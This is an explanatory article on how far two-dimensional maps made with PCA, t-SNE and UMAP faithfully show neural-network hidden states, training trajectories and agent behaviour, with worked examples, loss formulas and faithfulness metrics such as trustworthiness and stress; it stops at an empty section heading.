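# How reliable are two-dimensional maps of AI representations and trajectories?

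## What is a map of a model's representations, and what can be read from it?

A map of a model's representations is a picture, usually in two dimensions, of vectors (lists of numbers) taken from a neural network. Each dot stands for one vector, and a program places the dots to preserve some of the relations among the vectors. Researchers draw these maps because the vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, too many to visualize directly. They have mapped words, images, the internal states of a language model as it works out an answer, successive stages of training and, more recently, whole models and AI agents. When the dots have an order in time, lines or arrows often join them, which makes the picture look like a chart of where a system has been and where it is heading.

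A two-dimensional map cannot preserve every relation among vectors of several thousand numbers. How far a reader can trust a map therefore depends on which relation they want to read from it and whether the method used to make it was designed to preserve that relation.

### Vectors, distances and neighbours

A representation is the vector by which a network encodes an input or an internal state. "Embedding" means the same kind of vector, though some papers also use it for the finished map. A large language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers that add to it, and its value at any point in the stack is called a hidden state. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, a hidden state has 768 numbers. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) uses two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters,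 whose hidden states have 4,096 and 8,192 numbers. The space that contains these vectors is called the original space. Dimensionality reduction is any procedure that replaces the long vectors with short ones and is designed to preserve chosen relations among them.

A model produces many vectors for a single input, so whoever makes a map must choose which ones to draw. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) recorded vectors at six points in each of the 32 blocks of a LLaMa model, or 192 vectors per token.

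To say that two vectors are close, one needs a measure of distance, and two are common. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line kind: subtract the vectors entry by entry, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. Cosine similarity compares directions only: multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products and divide by the lengths of both vectors. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, and one minus this number is the cosine distance. Take three vectors of three numbers each, A = (1, 2, 2), B = (2, 4, 4) and C = (2, 2, 1):

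| Pair | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| A and C | 1.41 | 0.11 |
| B and C | 3.61 | 0.11 |

The nearest vector to A is C by the first measure and B by the second, because B is A at twice the length. In LLaMa, the hidden state of the first token is usually far longer than the others. Ning and colleagues found that a few such vectors can hide the structure among the rest. They left those vectors out of some maps, scaled all vectors to the same length in others, and used cosine distance for their UMAP plots.

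A nearest-neighbour graph is a network that links each point to the *k* points closest to it in the original space. With *k* = 1 and Euclidean distance, A and C link to each other, and B links to A, but A does not link back to B. B has a link even though no point lies near it, because every point is linked to its *k* nearest neighbours however far away they are.

Three reduction methods are common in the literature. PCA (principal component analysis) projects the vectors onto the directions along which they vary most. t-SNE converts the distances between the original vectors into similarities, then arranges the dots so that their similarities on the map match these as closely as possible, with most weight on near neighbours. UMAP builds a graph linking each vector to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the dots in two dimensions so that they would yield a similar graph. In *Stop Misusing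 t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis that relied on dimensionality reduction and found t-SNE in 75 and UMAP in 31.

### What researchers put on a map

In the simplest maps, each dot represents one input and there are no trajectories. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) includes a map of this kind. A language model turned each of 10,000 short texts into a vector, and t-SNE placed the vectors in two dimensions as dots, coloured by which of 17 categories each text belonged to.

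Other maps follow a trajectory, which is an ordered series of states. The shortest trajectories occur within a single answer. In *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026) studied small models that pass through six hidden states, each with 768 numbers, before they write anything. Each school mathematics problem therefore gives a path of six points. They used the full vectors to measure the length of each step by Euclidean distance and the turn between consecutive steps by the cosine, and used the maps only for viewing. In *The Geometry of Thought*, every generated token adds a point, so the length of the path depends on the length of the answer.

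An agent leaves a different sort of trail. An agent is a language model together with a harness, the surrounding program that supplies it with observations and manages its history. Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, write its trajectory as

τ = (x, o₀, a₀, o₁, …, a_{T−1}, o_T),

where x is the task, each o is an observation and each a is an action. These are texts and commands, which someone must first turn into vectors. In *Heterogeneous Agent Cohorts for Safe Open-Ended Exploration with Runtime Constraint Memory* (2026), a separate text-embedding model converts the actions up to a given step into 1,536 numbers, and t-SNE or PCA then supplies a position on the page. A path on such a map traces how the embedding model places a record of actions. It contains no hidden state of the agent itself. As in the work of Duraipandian and colleagues, all distances come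 from the original space, here by cosine.

A network's parameters also follow a trajectory during training. A checkpoint is a copy of those parameters saved partway through. Lorch (2016), in *Visualizing Deep Network Training Trajectories with PCA*, saved one every 5 iterations of a 5,000-iteration run, which gave 1,000 vectors of 145,578 numbers each. These vectors hold the network's parameters rather than its encoding of an input, so they are not strictly representations, but researchers reduce them to two dimensions and plot them in the same way.

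Finally, a dot can represent a whole model. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models* describes each of 1,018 language models by 10,000 log-likelihoods, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to 10,000 fixed texts. Fujikawa and colleagues apply the idea to agents. They put 100 language models into the same harness and score each on 10,388 recorded steps, so each agent becomes one point even though its behaviour unfolds over time. Such a map has no time order. Colouring the dots by release date adds the order in which the models were released, but this doesn't show how any single system changed.

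### Five readings of a map

People take five kinds of claim from these pictures. In rising order of ambition, with what each assumes:

- *These points are neighbours.* Closeness on the map reproduces closeness in the original space, and closeness there corresponds to some likeness of meaning or behaviour.
- *These points form a group.* The blank space around the dots corresponds to a region of the original space that holds few vectors, and the layout did not create it.
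- *These groups are far apart.* The map has one scale throughout, so that a centimetre of blank paper means as much in one corner as in another.
- *The system moved this way.* Somebody recorded the order of the states, all of them went through the same reduction, and the movement on the page keeps a good part of the movement in the original space.
- *The system will go there.* Position on the map, perhaps with the recent direction of travel, is enough to settle what comes next, and the regularity extends to times or systems outside the record.

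In their review, Jeon and colleagues identify seven tasks for which analysts use these maps. t-SNE and UMAP are suited to finding neighbours, outliers and clusters. PCA and a related method called multidimensional scaling are better for judging the distance between points, the separation of labelled classes, the distance between clusters and the density of a cluster. They say this is because t-SNE and UMAP treat similarity almost as a yes-or-no matter (neighbour or not), whereas PCA treats distance as a quantity. The review compares the methods only with one another, so the better method for a task may still mislead on a particular data set. None of the seven tasks concerns movement.

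Even the modest claim about neighbours leans on an assumption that no drawing method can supply, namely that distance in the original space means something. For maps of whole models there is a mathematical argument that it does. Let q_i be the vector of log-likelihoods of model i after centring (subtracting the model's own average and then the average over all models), and let N be the number of texts. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models* derives the approximation

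2 KL(p_i, p_j) ≈ ‖q_i − q_j‖² / N,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how differently two models spread their probability over texts. The approximation holds when both models are close to the distribution that the texts came from. Hidden states come with no such general guarantee, and what their distances mean is something to find out by experiment.

Claims about movement depend heavily on the axes. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, discuss a plot of training that uses one axis from the first checkpoint to the last and a second axis in a random direction. The path looks nearly straight, but this is misleading because a random axis captures almost none of the sideways motion. In a space of n dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, with a typical cosine of about √(2/(πn)), or roughly 0.002 for the 145,578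 parameters of Lorch's network. Points also need common axes if a reader is to compare them. *Retrieve, Integrate, and Synthesize* (2026) fits a single PCA to the hidden states of a trained model, those of the base model and the vectors of the vocabulary before drawing paths among them.

The claim about the future has a further problem, even if everything the map shows is accurate. Suppose a map keeps only the first two of three numbers. The states (1, 2, 2) and (1, 2, 9) then appear as the same dot. If the third number determines what happens next, the two systems move in different directions from that dot, so no single arrow there can be right for both.

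### What counts as a prediction

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, separates three uses of statistical models: summarising data compactly (description), testing causal hypotheses (explanation), and producing values for new or future observations (prediction). Prediction includes forecasting the state at time t + k from the record up to time t. A map on its own is a description, and even a good description may not predict anything.

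From here on, a prediction is a claim about a later state or an outcome, tested on held-out cases and compared with a simple baseline. Held-out cases are those not used to build the map or fit the predictor. They are needed because a predictor usually does worse on new data than on the data it was fitted to. According to the formulas in *Designing for Prediction* (2026), a predictor cannot, on average, account for a larger share of the variation in an outcome in new cases than the same variables account for in the whole population. How far it falls below that limit depends on the number of cases, the number of variables and how the variables are arranged. This is a concern when each hidden state has 4,096 variables and there are only a few hundred cases.

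The baseline shows whether a much simpler method would predict just as well. For a trajectory, it might be the guess that the system stays where it is or keeps moving in its present direction. Fujikawa and colleagues use baselines for predicting outcomes. They hold out one of their 100 models at a time and use the results of the other 99 to predict how often it will succeed at a set of tasks. They compare predictors based on the model's coordinates with much simpler ones, such as its parameter count or the average of its model family. On MiniWoB++, a collection of small web tasks, one of the coordinate methods reached a correlation of 0.56 with the true success rates, but parameter count alone reached 0.64. On household tasks in a text-based simulator, the coordinate methods were clearly better. These methods used coordinates in the original space, and t-SNE was used only to draw the map.

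Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2018), in *The preregistration revolution*, call a hypothesis formed from existing observations a postdiction, and they warn that mistaking it for a tested prediction makes findings less credible. This mistake is easy to make with maps because the same data can be shown in many views. Lorch projected each training run onto every pair and triplet of the top 12 principal components (66 pairs and 220 triplets) and chose the published views by hand to bring out visual features. That is a reasonable way to explore, and Lorch is open about it, but a pattern found this way still needs to be tested on a run that nobody has looked at.

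The final point of a path deserves particular suspicion. Li and colleagues draw a finished training run by subtracting the last checkpoint from every earlier one and applying PCA to the differences. This method needs the last checkpoint before it can draw anything, and it places that checkpoint at zero, so the path ends there whatever happened in training. For example, two runs of a network with three parameters might both start at (0, 0, 0) and move to (1, 0, 0). The first then passes through (1, 2, 0) and ends at (1, 4, 0), while the second passes through (1, 0, 2) and ends at (1, 0, 4). Both runs produce the same picture, apart from a possible mirror flip. The path takes a short step, turns at a right angle and runs straight to the origin. Yet the runs finish in different places, and they were identical up to the second checkpoint.

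To test whether such a map can predict training, a researcher would have to fix the axes early, say after 1,000 of 5,000 iterations, predict where the run will end, and compare the error with that of a baseline, such as assuming that the run stays where it is. Lorch came close to proposing this test. The first principal component rose steadily throughout every successful run, and Lorch asked whether the axes settle early enough in training for anyone to exploit that rise in advance. The plots could not show whether they do, because the component was computed from the complete run each time.

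## How do PCA, t-SNE and UMAP turn many dimensions into two?

A two-dimensional map cannot preserve all the distances among high-dimensional vectors, so every mapping method distorts some of them. In PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, a loss function determines which ones. This formula scores how badly a layout of dots mismatches the original vectors, and the program looks for a layout with a low score. Because some mismatches raise the score a lot and others hardly at all, the loss function also determines which features of the map carry information.

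### Why something must be lost

At most three points in a plane can all be the same distance from one another. If two dots on a sheet of paper are one unit apart, only two positions are one unit from both, one on each side of the line through the dots. A third dot can take one of these positions, forming an equilateral triangle, but a fourth dot in the other position would be √3 ≈ 1.73 units from the third. Three dimensions allow four equidistant points (the corners of a regular tetrahedron), and d dimensions allow d + 1. A hidden state in GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, which allow 769.

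Here are three ways to draw four points that are all one unit apart:

| Layout | Distances on the map |
|---|---|
| Square | four of 1.00, two of 1.41 |
| Rhombus made of two equilateral triangles | five of 1.00, one of 1.73 |
| Triangle with a dot at its centre | three of 1.00, three of 0.58 |

The rhombus preserves the most distances exactly. The square, once shrunk by about 15 per cent, has the smallest sum of squared errors. Each layout also shows something that isn't in the data. The triangle, for example, has one point at its center, though none of the four points is more central than the others.

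Real data can come close to this case. Lambert, Couplet and colleagues (2024) explain in *FUnc-SNE* that distances become more alike as the number of dimensions grows, so high-dimensional vectors tend to be nearly equidistant. If 768 coordinates vary independently along a bell curve, the distances between random pairs of vectors typically differ from their average by about 2.6 per cent, compared with about 52 per cent for two coordinates. Coordinates in real data usually depend on one another, which lowers the effective number of dimensions, but Lambert and colleagues note that most data sets still have considerably more than two or three.

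*Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) describes a related difficulty, the crowding problem. In ten dimensions, a ball's volume grows with the tenth power of its radius. If points fill the ball evenly, only one in 1,024 lies within half the radius of the centre, compared with one in four on a flat disc. Most points in the ball are at a moderate distance from the centre, and a plane has too little area at that distance to hold them. A map that places the nearest neighbours at the right distance must therefore place most of the other points much too far away.

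### PCA

PCA finds the flat sheet through the data on which the shadows of the points spread out most. Let x̄ be the average of the n vectors. The covariance matrix

C = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ

records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together. The variance of the data along a direction u of length 1 is uᵀCu. The direction that makes this as large as possible satisfies

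C u = λ u,

which means that u is an eigenvector of C, a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. Its eigenvalue λ is the variance along it. PCA takes the two eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, u₁ and u₂, and places each vector x at

y = (u₁ᵀ(x − x̄), u₂ᵀ(x − x̄)).

PCA's projection keeps the most variance of any linear projection onto two dimensions. It also has the smallest reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between the vectors and their projections. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, report that the first two-dimensional PCA plot they could find was in a 1960 paper on the shells of 48 turtles.

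The explained variance is the share of the total variance that the map keeps, (λ₁ + λ₂) divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. For example, the four points (3, 2, 1), (3, −2, −1), (−3, 2, −1) and (−3, −2, 1) have an average of zero, uncorrelated coordinates, and variances of 9, 4 and 1 along the three axes. PCA drops the third coordinate and keeps 13/14 of the variance, or 93 per cent. The squared distances between all pairs of points add up to 224 in the original space and 208 on the map, so the map also keeps 93 per cent of that total. The explained variance is therefore an average over pairs, weighted towards the distant ones, and does not show how well the map reproduces the distance between any particular pair.

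PCA has no single best plane for four or more points that are all the same distance apart. For the tetrahedron with vertices (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), all three eigenvalues equal 1, so every plane keeps two-thirds of the variance. The picture may be a square or a triangle with a dot in the middle, depending on which plane the software returns.

A linear projection of this kind never lengthens a distance, so two dots that are five units apart on the map come from vectors at least five units apart. Dots that coincide, however, may come from vectors that are far apart in the dropped directions. If two states change by the same vector v, both dots move by (u₁ᵀv, u₂ᵀv), wherever they started. Straight lines stay straight and midpoints stay midpoints. An arrow showing a step in a trajectory on a PCA map can still be shorter than the actual change, and a change that lies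 wholly in the dropped directions does not appear at all.

### t-SNE

The similarities that t-SNE tries to preserve are probabilities. Imagine that point i picks one other point as its neighbour, with a chance that falls off with distance along a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on i. The probability that it picks j is

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²).

The width σᵢ determines how far the curve reaches, and each point has its own. The user sets it indirectly by choosing a perplexity. The perplexity of a point is 2 to the power H, where H is the entropy of its probabilities in bits (a measure of how evenly they are spread), and it works as a smooth count of neighbours. Suppose that a point has only three others around it, at distances 1, 2 and 3:

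| | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the neighbour at distance 1 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Probability of the neighbour at distance 2 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Probability of the neighbour at distance 3 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Perplexity | 1.7 | 2.8 |

For each point, the program searches for the σᵢ that gives the requested perplexity, typically between 5 and 50. The curve is narrower for points in denser regions. If all the distances in the table were ten times as large, each σᵢ would be too, and the probabilities would stay the same.

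The two directions usually disagree, since i may be an important neighbour for j without the reverse being true. t-SNE averages them:

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n.

Each point's own probabilities add up to 1, so even an outlier has a noticeable share of the total, and the loss constrains where its dot goes.

On the map, t-SNE measures similarity with a different curve. For dots at yᵢ and yⱼ,

wᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²), and qᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ / Σ_{k≠l} wₖₗ.

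This curve is a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose it to relieve the crowding because its tails are heavier than a Gaussian's. An older method, SNE, used the Gaussian exp(−d²), where d is the distance between two dots on the map. Two dots with a hundredth of the greatest possible similarity are 2.1 units apart under SNE and nearly 10 units apart under t-SNE. Moderately distant points therefore have room to spread out, but the gaps between groups widen and distances on the map are no longer proportional to the original ones.

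The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of similarities:

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ).

t-SNE penalises separating close neighbours much more than placing distant points together. If a pair has p = 0.1 and the map gives it q = 0.001, so that close neighbours end up far apart, its term adds 0.46 to the loss. If the values are reversed, so that distant points end up close together, the term is −0.005. The second error still raises the loss indirectly, because the q values must add up to 1 and similarity given to this pair is lost to others, but van der Maaten and Hinton note that this penalty is small.

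Since the p values add up to 1, the loss can also be written as a constant plus

−Σᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ log wᵢⱼ + log Σ_{k≠l} wₖₗ.

The first term gets smaller as the dots of neighbouring points approach one another. The second gets smaller as dots move apart, whichever points they represent. The gradient, which gives the direction in which moving dot i would raise the loss fastest, combines them:

∂KL/∂yᵢ = 4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ) wᵢⱼ (yᵢ − yⱼ).

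The program repeatedly moves every dot a small step against its gradient. This pulls two dots together when p is greater than q, meaning their vectors are more similar than the dots are, and pushes them apart when q is greater than p. Van der Maaten and Hinton compare the result to a set of springs between the dots.

The experiments in "Visualizing Data using t-SNE" first used PCA to cut the data to 30 dimensions, so their maps also lack whatever PCA dropped. The dots started as a tiny random cloud and moved for 1,000 steps. During the first 50, the program multiplied every p by 4, which pulls neighbours into tight clumps and leaves space for whole clumps to move past each other. The loss has many local minima, so different starting positions can produce different maps.

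The t-SNE loss can be zero even when the map doesn't preserve the distances between points. The four corners of a regular tetrahedron are all the same distance apart, so every ordered pair has p = 1/12. If the map puts all four dots in the same place, every pair has w = 1 and q = 1/12. The loss is then zero, because the four points are equally similar to one another in both spaces.

### UMAP

UMAP is based on a theory about curved surfaces and their topology, but McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) also describe it as a computation on a weighted nearest-neighbour graph.

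For each point i, the program finds the k nearest other points. It sets ρᵢ to the distance of the nearest one (ignoring exact duplicates) and gives each link from i to a neighbour j the weight

v(j|i) = exp(−max(0, d(xᵢ, xⱼ) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ),

with σᵢ chosen so that the k weights add up to log₂ k. Take again a point with neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, and let k = 3. Then ρ = 1, the weights must add up to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58, and the solution is σ ≈ 1.13. The weights are 1, 0.41 and 0.17. As in t-SNE, multiplying all the distances by ten would leave them unchanged.

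Subtracting ρ guarantees that every point has at least one link of full weight, however isolated it is. In the earlier example, the links from A to C (1.41 units long) and from B to A (3.00 units long) both get a weight of 1. The theory behind this step assumes that the data are spread evenly over a curved surface and that any apparent unevenness comes from using the wrong distance scale, so UMAP gives each point its own scale.

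These rulers conflict, since i and j may give their link different weights. UMAP combines the two by the rule

vᵢⱼ = v(j|i) + v(i|j) − v(j|i) v(i|j).

UMAP combines the two weights between a pair of points as if they were the probabilities of two independent links, taking the probability that at least one exists. Weights of 0.4 and 0.5 give 0.7. If only one of the points has a link to the other, that link keeps its full weight, whereas t-SNE's averaging would halve it.

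The similarity of two dots on the map is

wᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + a ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖^{2b}).

The software works out a and b from a setting, the minimum distance, that controls how tightly dots may pack. The defaults give a ≈ 1.93 and b ≈ 0.79, and a = b = 1 would give t-SNE's curve. UMAP does not divide these similarities by their sum. It compares each pair separately through a cross-entropy loss:

Σᵢⱼ [ vᵢⱼ log(vᵢⱼ / wᵢⱼ) + (1 − vᵢⱼ) log((1 − vᵢⱼ) / (1 − wᵢⱼ)) ].

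The first term attracts dots whose points have a strong link. The second repels dots whose points have a weak link or none.

Most pairs of dots have no link, so computing every repulsion would be slow for a large data set. UMAP therefore uses negative sampling. It goes through the links, picking each with a probability equal to its weight, and pulls the two linked dots together. After each pull, it selects a few other dots at random and pushes one of the two dots away from them, treating them as unlinked. Lambert and colleagues call this a very coarse approximation that gains speed but may reduce the quality of the structures it extracts.

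Because of the sampling, the software also does not quite minimise the published loss. For four equidistant points and k = 3, every weight is 1, so the repulsive term vanishes. The loss is then lowest when the four dots coincide, but the software's random pushes keep them apart.

McInnes and colleagues point out that the axes of a UMAP map have no specific meaning. On a PCA map, a move to the right represents a known combination of changes in the original coordinates, but on a UMAP map it may represent different changes in different parts of the map. The same is true of t-SNE, so arrows on either kind of map are much harder to interpret than arrows on a PCA map.

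### What happens to large distances

If two groups of 100 points, each group one unit across, move from 100 to 1,000 units apart, the gap between them on a PCA map grows about tenfold.

With a perplexity of 30, t-SNE's loss does not change. The bell curves are narrower than the groups, so p for a pair of points from different groups involves a number like exp(−5,000) in one case and exp(−500,000) in the other, and a computer rounds both to zero. With k = 15, UMAP's loss does not change either. All 15 nearest neighbours of every point lie in its own group, so the graph has no links between groups, and the loss depends on the original data only through this graph. Fast versions of t-SNE also set p to zero for all but the nearest neighbours.

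A pair with p or v equal to zero still affects the map because its dots repel each other, but the strength of that repulsion depends only on where the dots are on the page. In t-SNE it is proportional to d/(1 + d²)², where d is the distance between the dots, so it is about 250 times weaker at d = 10 than at d = 1. No attraction balances the repulsion between the two groups, so they drift apart ever more slowly until the program stops. The width of the final gap therefore depends on the starting positions and the number of steps, not on whether the groups were originally 100 or 1,000 units apart.

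When the data are continuous, large distances still influence the map indirectly. If A neighbours B, B neighbours C and so on to Z, the chain of attractions limits where Z can go relative to A. McInnes and colleagues claim that UMAP arguably captures more of the large-scale structure than t-SNE. They base this on visual comparisons of maps, such as maps of handwritten digits in which similar digits lie near each other. They also concede that UMAP may not be the best choice for someone mainly interested in large-scale structure, because it is based on the assumption that local distances matter more than long ones.

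PCA has the opposite bias because it works with squared distances. A pair of points ten times as far apart counts a hundred times as much, so fine detail within a group hardly affects the axes. Metric multidimensional scaling (MDS) places dots so that their distances match a given set of distances as closely as possible, and it is also influenced mostly by large distances.

PHATE, which Moon, van Dijk and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Visualizing Structure and Transitions in High-Dimensional Biological Data*, starts with similarities between neighbours and ends with MDS. It converts distances into similarities that fall quickly as distance grows, then turns these into the probabilities of a random walk from point to point. From these it calculates where a walk starting at each point is likely to be after t steps. A walk is likely to get from one point to another if many short routes connect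 them, while a single stray point that bridges two regions has little effect. PHATE then compares the full lists of probabilities for every pair of starting points, using a logarithmic or similar scale so that the nearest points don't dominate the result. MDS arranges the dots to match these differences. Large distances therefore count in PHATE's loss, but they are distances between random walks, which depend on the similarities from the first step.

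### Where a new point goes

Once PCA has found x̄, u₁ and u₂, the formula for y gives a position for any vector, including one recorded later. Standard t-SNE gives positions only for the vectors it received. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, stress that each position depends on all the inputs together, so no function takes a single vector to a position on the map.

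In an early test of t-SNE, Van der Maaten and Hinton mapped 6,000 images of handwritten digits and gave each digit the label of the nearest one among those with known labels. The error rate was 5.13 per cent using positions on the map and 5.75 per cent using the original 784 pixel values, which is good evidence that the map preserved useful neighbours. However, t-SNE had placed all 6,000 images together, including those whose labels were then predicted, so the test does not show how the map would handle a digit added afterwards. Van der Maaten and Hinton left a version of t-SNE that could do so to future work.

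Suppose a researcher has mapped the first 50 checkpoints of a training run and wants to see where the 51st falls. Running t-SNE again with all 51 vectors may move all the old dots, and the new checkpoint will influence the map that is supposed to predict its position. The researcher can instead keep the 50 dots fixed and search only for the position of the new one that gives the lowest t-SNE loss. Liu and colleagues tested whether this is reasonable by deleting one point from a data set and comparing the maps before and after. For 1,000 to 5,000 points, the average change was between 3 and 8 per cent of the overall size of the layout.

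Freezing the map gives every vector a position, but similar vectors can get very different positions. Liu and colleagues made a t-SNE map of 500 points from two overlapping groups, then moved an extra point in a straight line from the centre of one group to the centre of the other. The loss for the extra point's dot on the map had two separate low points, one in each cluster. The dot was still on one side when the point had covered 47 per cent of the distance, but had jumped to the other by 48 per cent. Zhang and Mueller (2026), in *Understanding Differentiable Embeddings Through Differential and Integral Geometry*, gradually blended an image of trousers into an image of a sneaker and placed each frame on a fixed t-SNE map. The dot again jumped across the gap between two clusters. A steady change in a model could look like a sudden switch for the same reason.

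A program that maps a trajectory usually starts its search for each new dot position from the previous position. Zhang and Mueller show that the dot's position can then depend on the route the vector took, so if a vector travels round a loop and returns to its starting value, its dot may end up somewhere else on the map. This cannot happen with an explicit function such as PCA, which always gives the same vector the same position.

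UMAP's software includes a transform function that places new points while freezing the old ones. It finds a new vector's k nearest neighbours among the old vectors, starts the new dot at a weighted average of their positions on the map, and then adjusts it. This method handles novelty badly. Every new vector has k nearest neighbours, and the program rescales their weights however far away they are, so a state unlike anything in the original data will normally still land among the old dots or close to them. A system moving into new states could therefore appear to be settling into familiar ones. PCA can also hide novelty, but only when the change lies in the directions it has dropped.

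*Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray, 2021) describes Parametric UMAP, a variant that trains a neural network with UMAP's loss to turn vectors into map positions. The trained network is an explicit function, so it always gives the same vector the same position, whichever path led to it. But the loss constrains the network only at the vectors used in training, so the position of a very different vector depends on how the network extrapolates.

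## How is the faithfulness of a map measured?

Researchers measure a map's faithfulness with quality metrics, formulas that compare the finished map with the original vectors, whichever method produced it. The loss that PCA, t-SNE or UMAP minimises is a poor measure of faithfulness because different methods have losses in different units, and t-SNE's loss can be zero even when the map puts four separate points in the same place.

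### Neighbours

A map can get neighbours wrong in two ways. Two dots may be close together although their vectors are not (a false neighbour), or two vectors may be close together although their dots are not (a missing neighbour). Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours and continuity penalises missing ones. *Trustworthy Dimensionality Reduction* (2024) credits both measures to Kaski and colleagues. In slightly simpler notation, they are

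T(k) = 1 − 2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1)) · Σᵢ Σ_{j∈Uₖ(i)} (r(i,j) − k)

C(k) = 1 − 2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1)) · Σᵢ Σ_{j∈Vₖ(i)} (r̂(i,j) − k).

Here n is the number of points, Uₖ(i) contains the false neighbours of point i and Vₖ(i) its missing ones. The rank r(i,j) is j's position when the points are ordered by distance from i in the original space, with the nearest at 1, and r̂(i,j) is its position when they are ordered by distance from i in the map. The penalty for a false neighbour is its rank in the original space minus k, so a point that is only just outside the true neighbourhood adds little. The fraction in front divides the total penalty by the largest total possible (provided k is less than half of n), so both scores lie between 0 and 1, with 1 the best. When k is small compared with n, a map with randomly placed dots has a trustworthiness of about 0.5, not 0.

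For example, suppose six points, A to F, lie along a line at 0, 1, 2, 10, 10.4 and 10.8. A map leaves A, B and C where they are but moves D, E and F to the other side of A, at −2.3, −1.9 and −1.5. With k = 2, the nearest neighbours of A are B and C in the original space, and B and F on the map. F is the farthest of the five other points from A in the original space, so its rank is 5 and it adds a penalty of 5 − 2 = 3. Every other point keeps both its neighbours. The largest possible total penalty is 6 × 2 × (12 − 6 − 1) / 2 = 30, so the trustworthiness is 1 − 3/30 = 0.9. For continuity, C is the fourth nearest point to A on the map, so the penalty is 4 − 2 = 2 and the continuity is 1 − 2/30 ≈ 0.93.

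Neighbour recall, a simpler measure, is the share of a point's k nearest neighbours in the original space that are still among its k nearest on the map, averaged over all points. *A new visual quality metric for Evaluating the performance of multidimensional projections* (2024) calls it neighbourhood preservation. In the example, 11 of the 12 neighbours are kept, so recall is 0.92. Unlike trustworthiness, recall does not depend on how far a point falls outside the k nearest.

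### Distances

Stress measures how much the distances on the map differ from the original ones. One common version is

stress = Σ (dᵢⱼ − δᵢⱼ)² / Σ δᵢⱼ²,

where δᵢⱼ is the distance between two vectors, dᵢⱼ is the distance between their dots, and both sums run over all pairs. Zero is perfect and there is no upper limit. A distance correlation instead measures whether pairs that are farther apart in the original space also tend to be farther apart on the map. The Pearson version uses the distances themselves. The rank version, also known as Shepard goodness, puts all the pairs in order of distance in each space and correlates the two orders, so 1 means that the order is the same.

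The table below compares three maps of the six points, with k = 2. The first is the map already described. The second moves D, E and F much farther, to −20, −19.6 and −19.2. The third is an exact copy of the original at twice the size.

| Map | Trustworthiness | Continuity | Recall | Stress | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, E, F moved close to A | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
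| D, E, F moved far past A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.43 | 0.57 |
| Exact copy, doubled | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The second map has perfect neighbour scores even though three points are on the wrong side and the gap between the groups has more than doubled. Stress has a different fault, which is that it also depends on the map's scale, and the scale of a t-SNE or UMAP map is arbitrary. The enlarged copy has a stress of 1.00, which is worse than the first map's, even though the first map is plainly wrong. A map with all six dots in one place would also have a stress of 1.00. Scale-normalised stress avoids the scale problem by first resizing the map to fit the original distances as well as possible.

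For large data sets, the rank correlation of distances mainly measures how well a map preserves large-scale layout. Among 1,000 points there are 499,500 pairs, and at most 15,000 of them (3 per cent) join a point to one of its 15 nearest neighbours. The other pairs largely determine the correlation. *Improving multidimensional projection quality with user-specific metrics and optimal scaling* (2024) describes the correlation as a way to measure how well a map preserves neighbourhoods, but that is doubtful for large data sets.

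### Which readings the scores support

Trustworthiness, continuity and recall help to check claims that two points are neighbours. High trustworthiness is evidence that dots close together on the map have fairly similar vectors, and high continuity is evidence that similar vectors have not ended up far apart on it. Scale-normalised stress and the distance correlations help to check claims that two groups are far apart.

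None of these scores directly tests whether a visible group exists in the data. Jeon, Kuo and colleagues (2023), in *Classes are not Clusters*, point out that a map can draw a cluster much more tightly than it should without creating any false or missing neighbours. If a loose cloud of 100 points shrinks to a tenth of its width on the map, every point in it may still have the same 15 nearest neighbours. Trustworthiness is then still 1, even though a reader sees a compact group with clear space around it. *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots* (2026) introduces the Gap Index, which attempts to score the blank areas themselves.

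The scores also do not test a direction or a forecast, because none of the formulas include time. Shuffling the order of the checkpoints in a training run would change the arrows joining them but leave every score the same. Even a map with zero stress, which would show every recorded step at its true length and every turn at its true angle, would only be an accurate record of the past.

### How a poor map can score well

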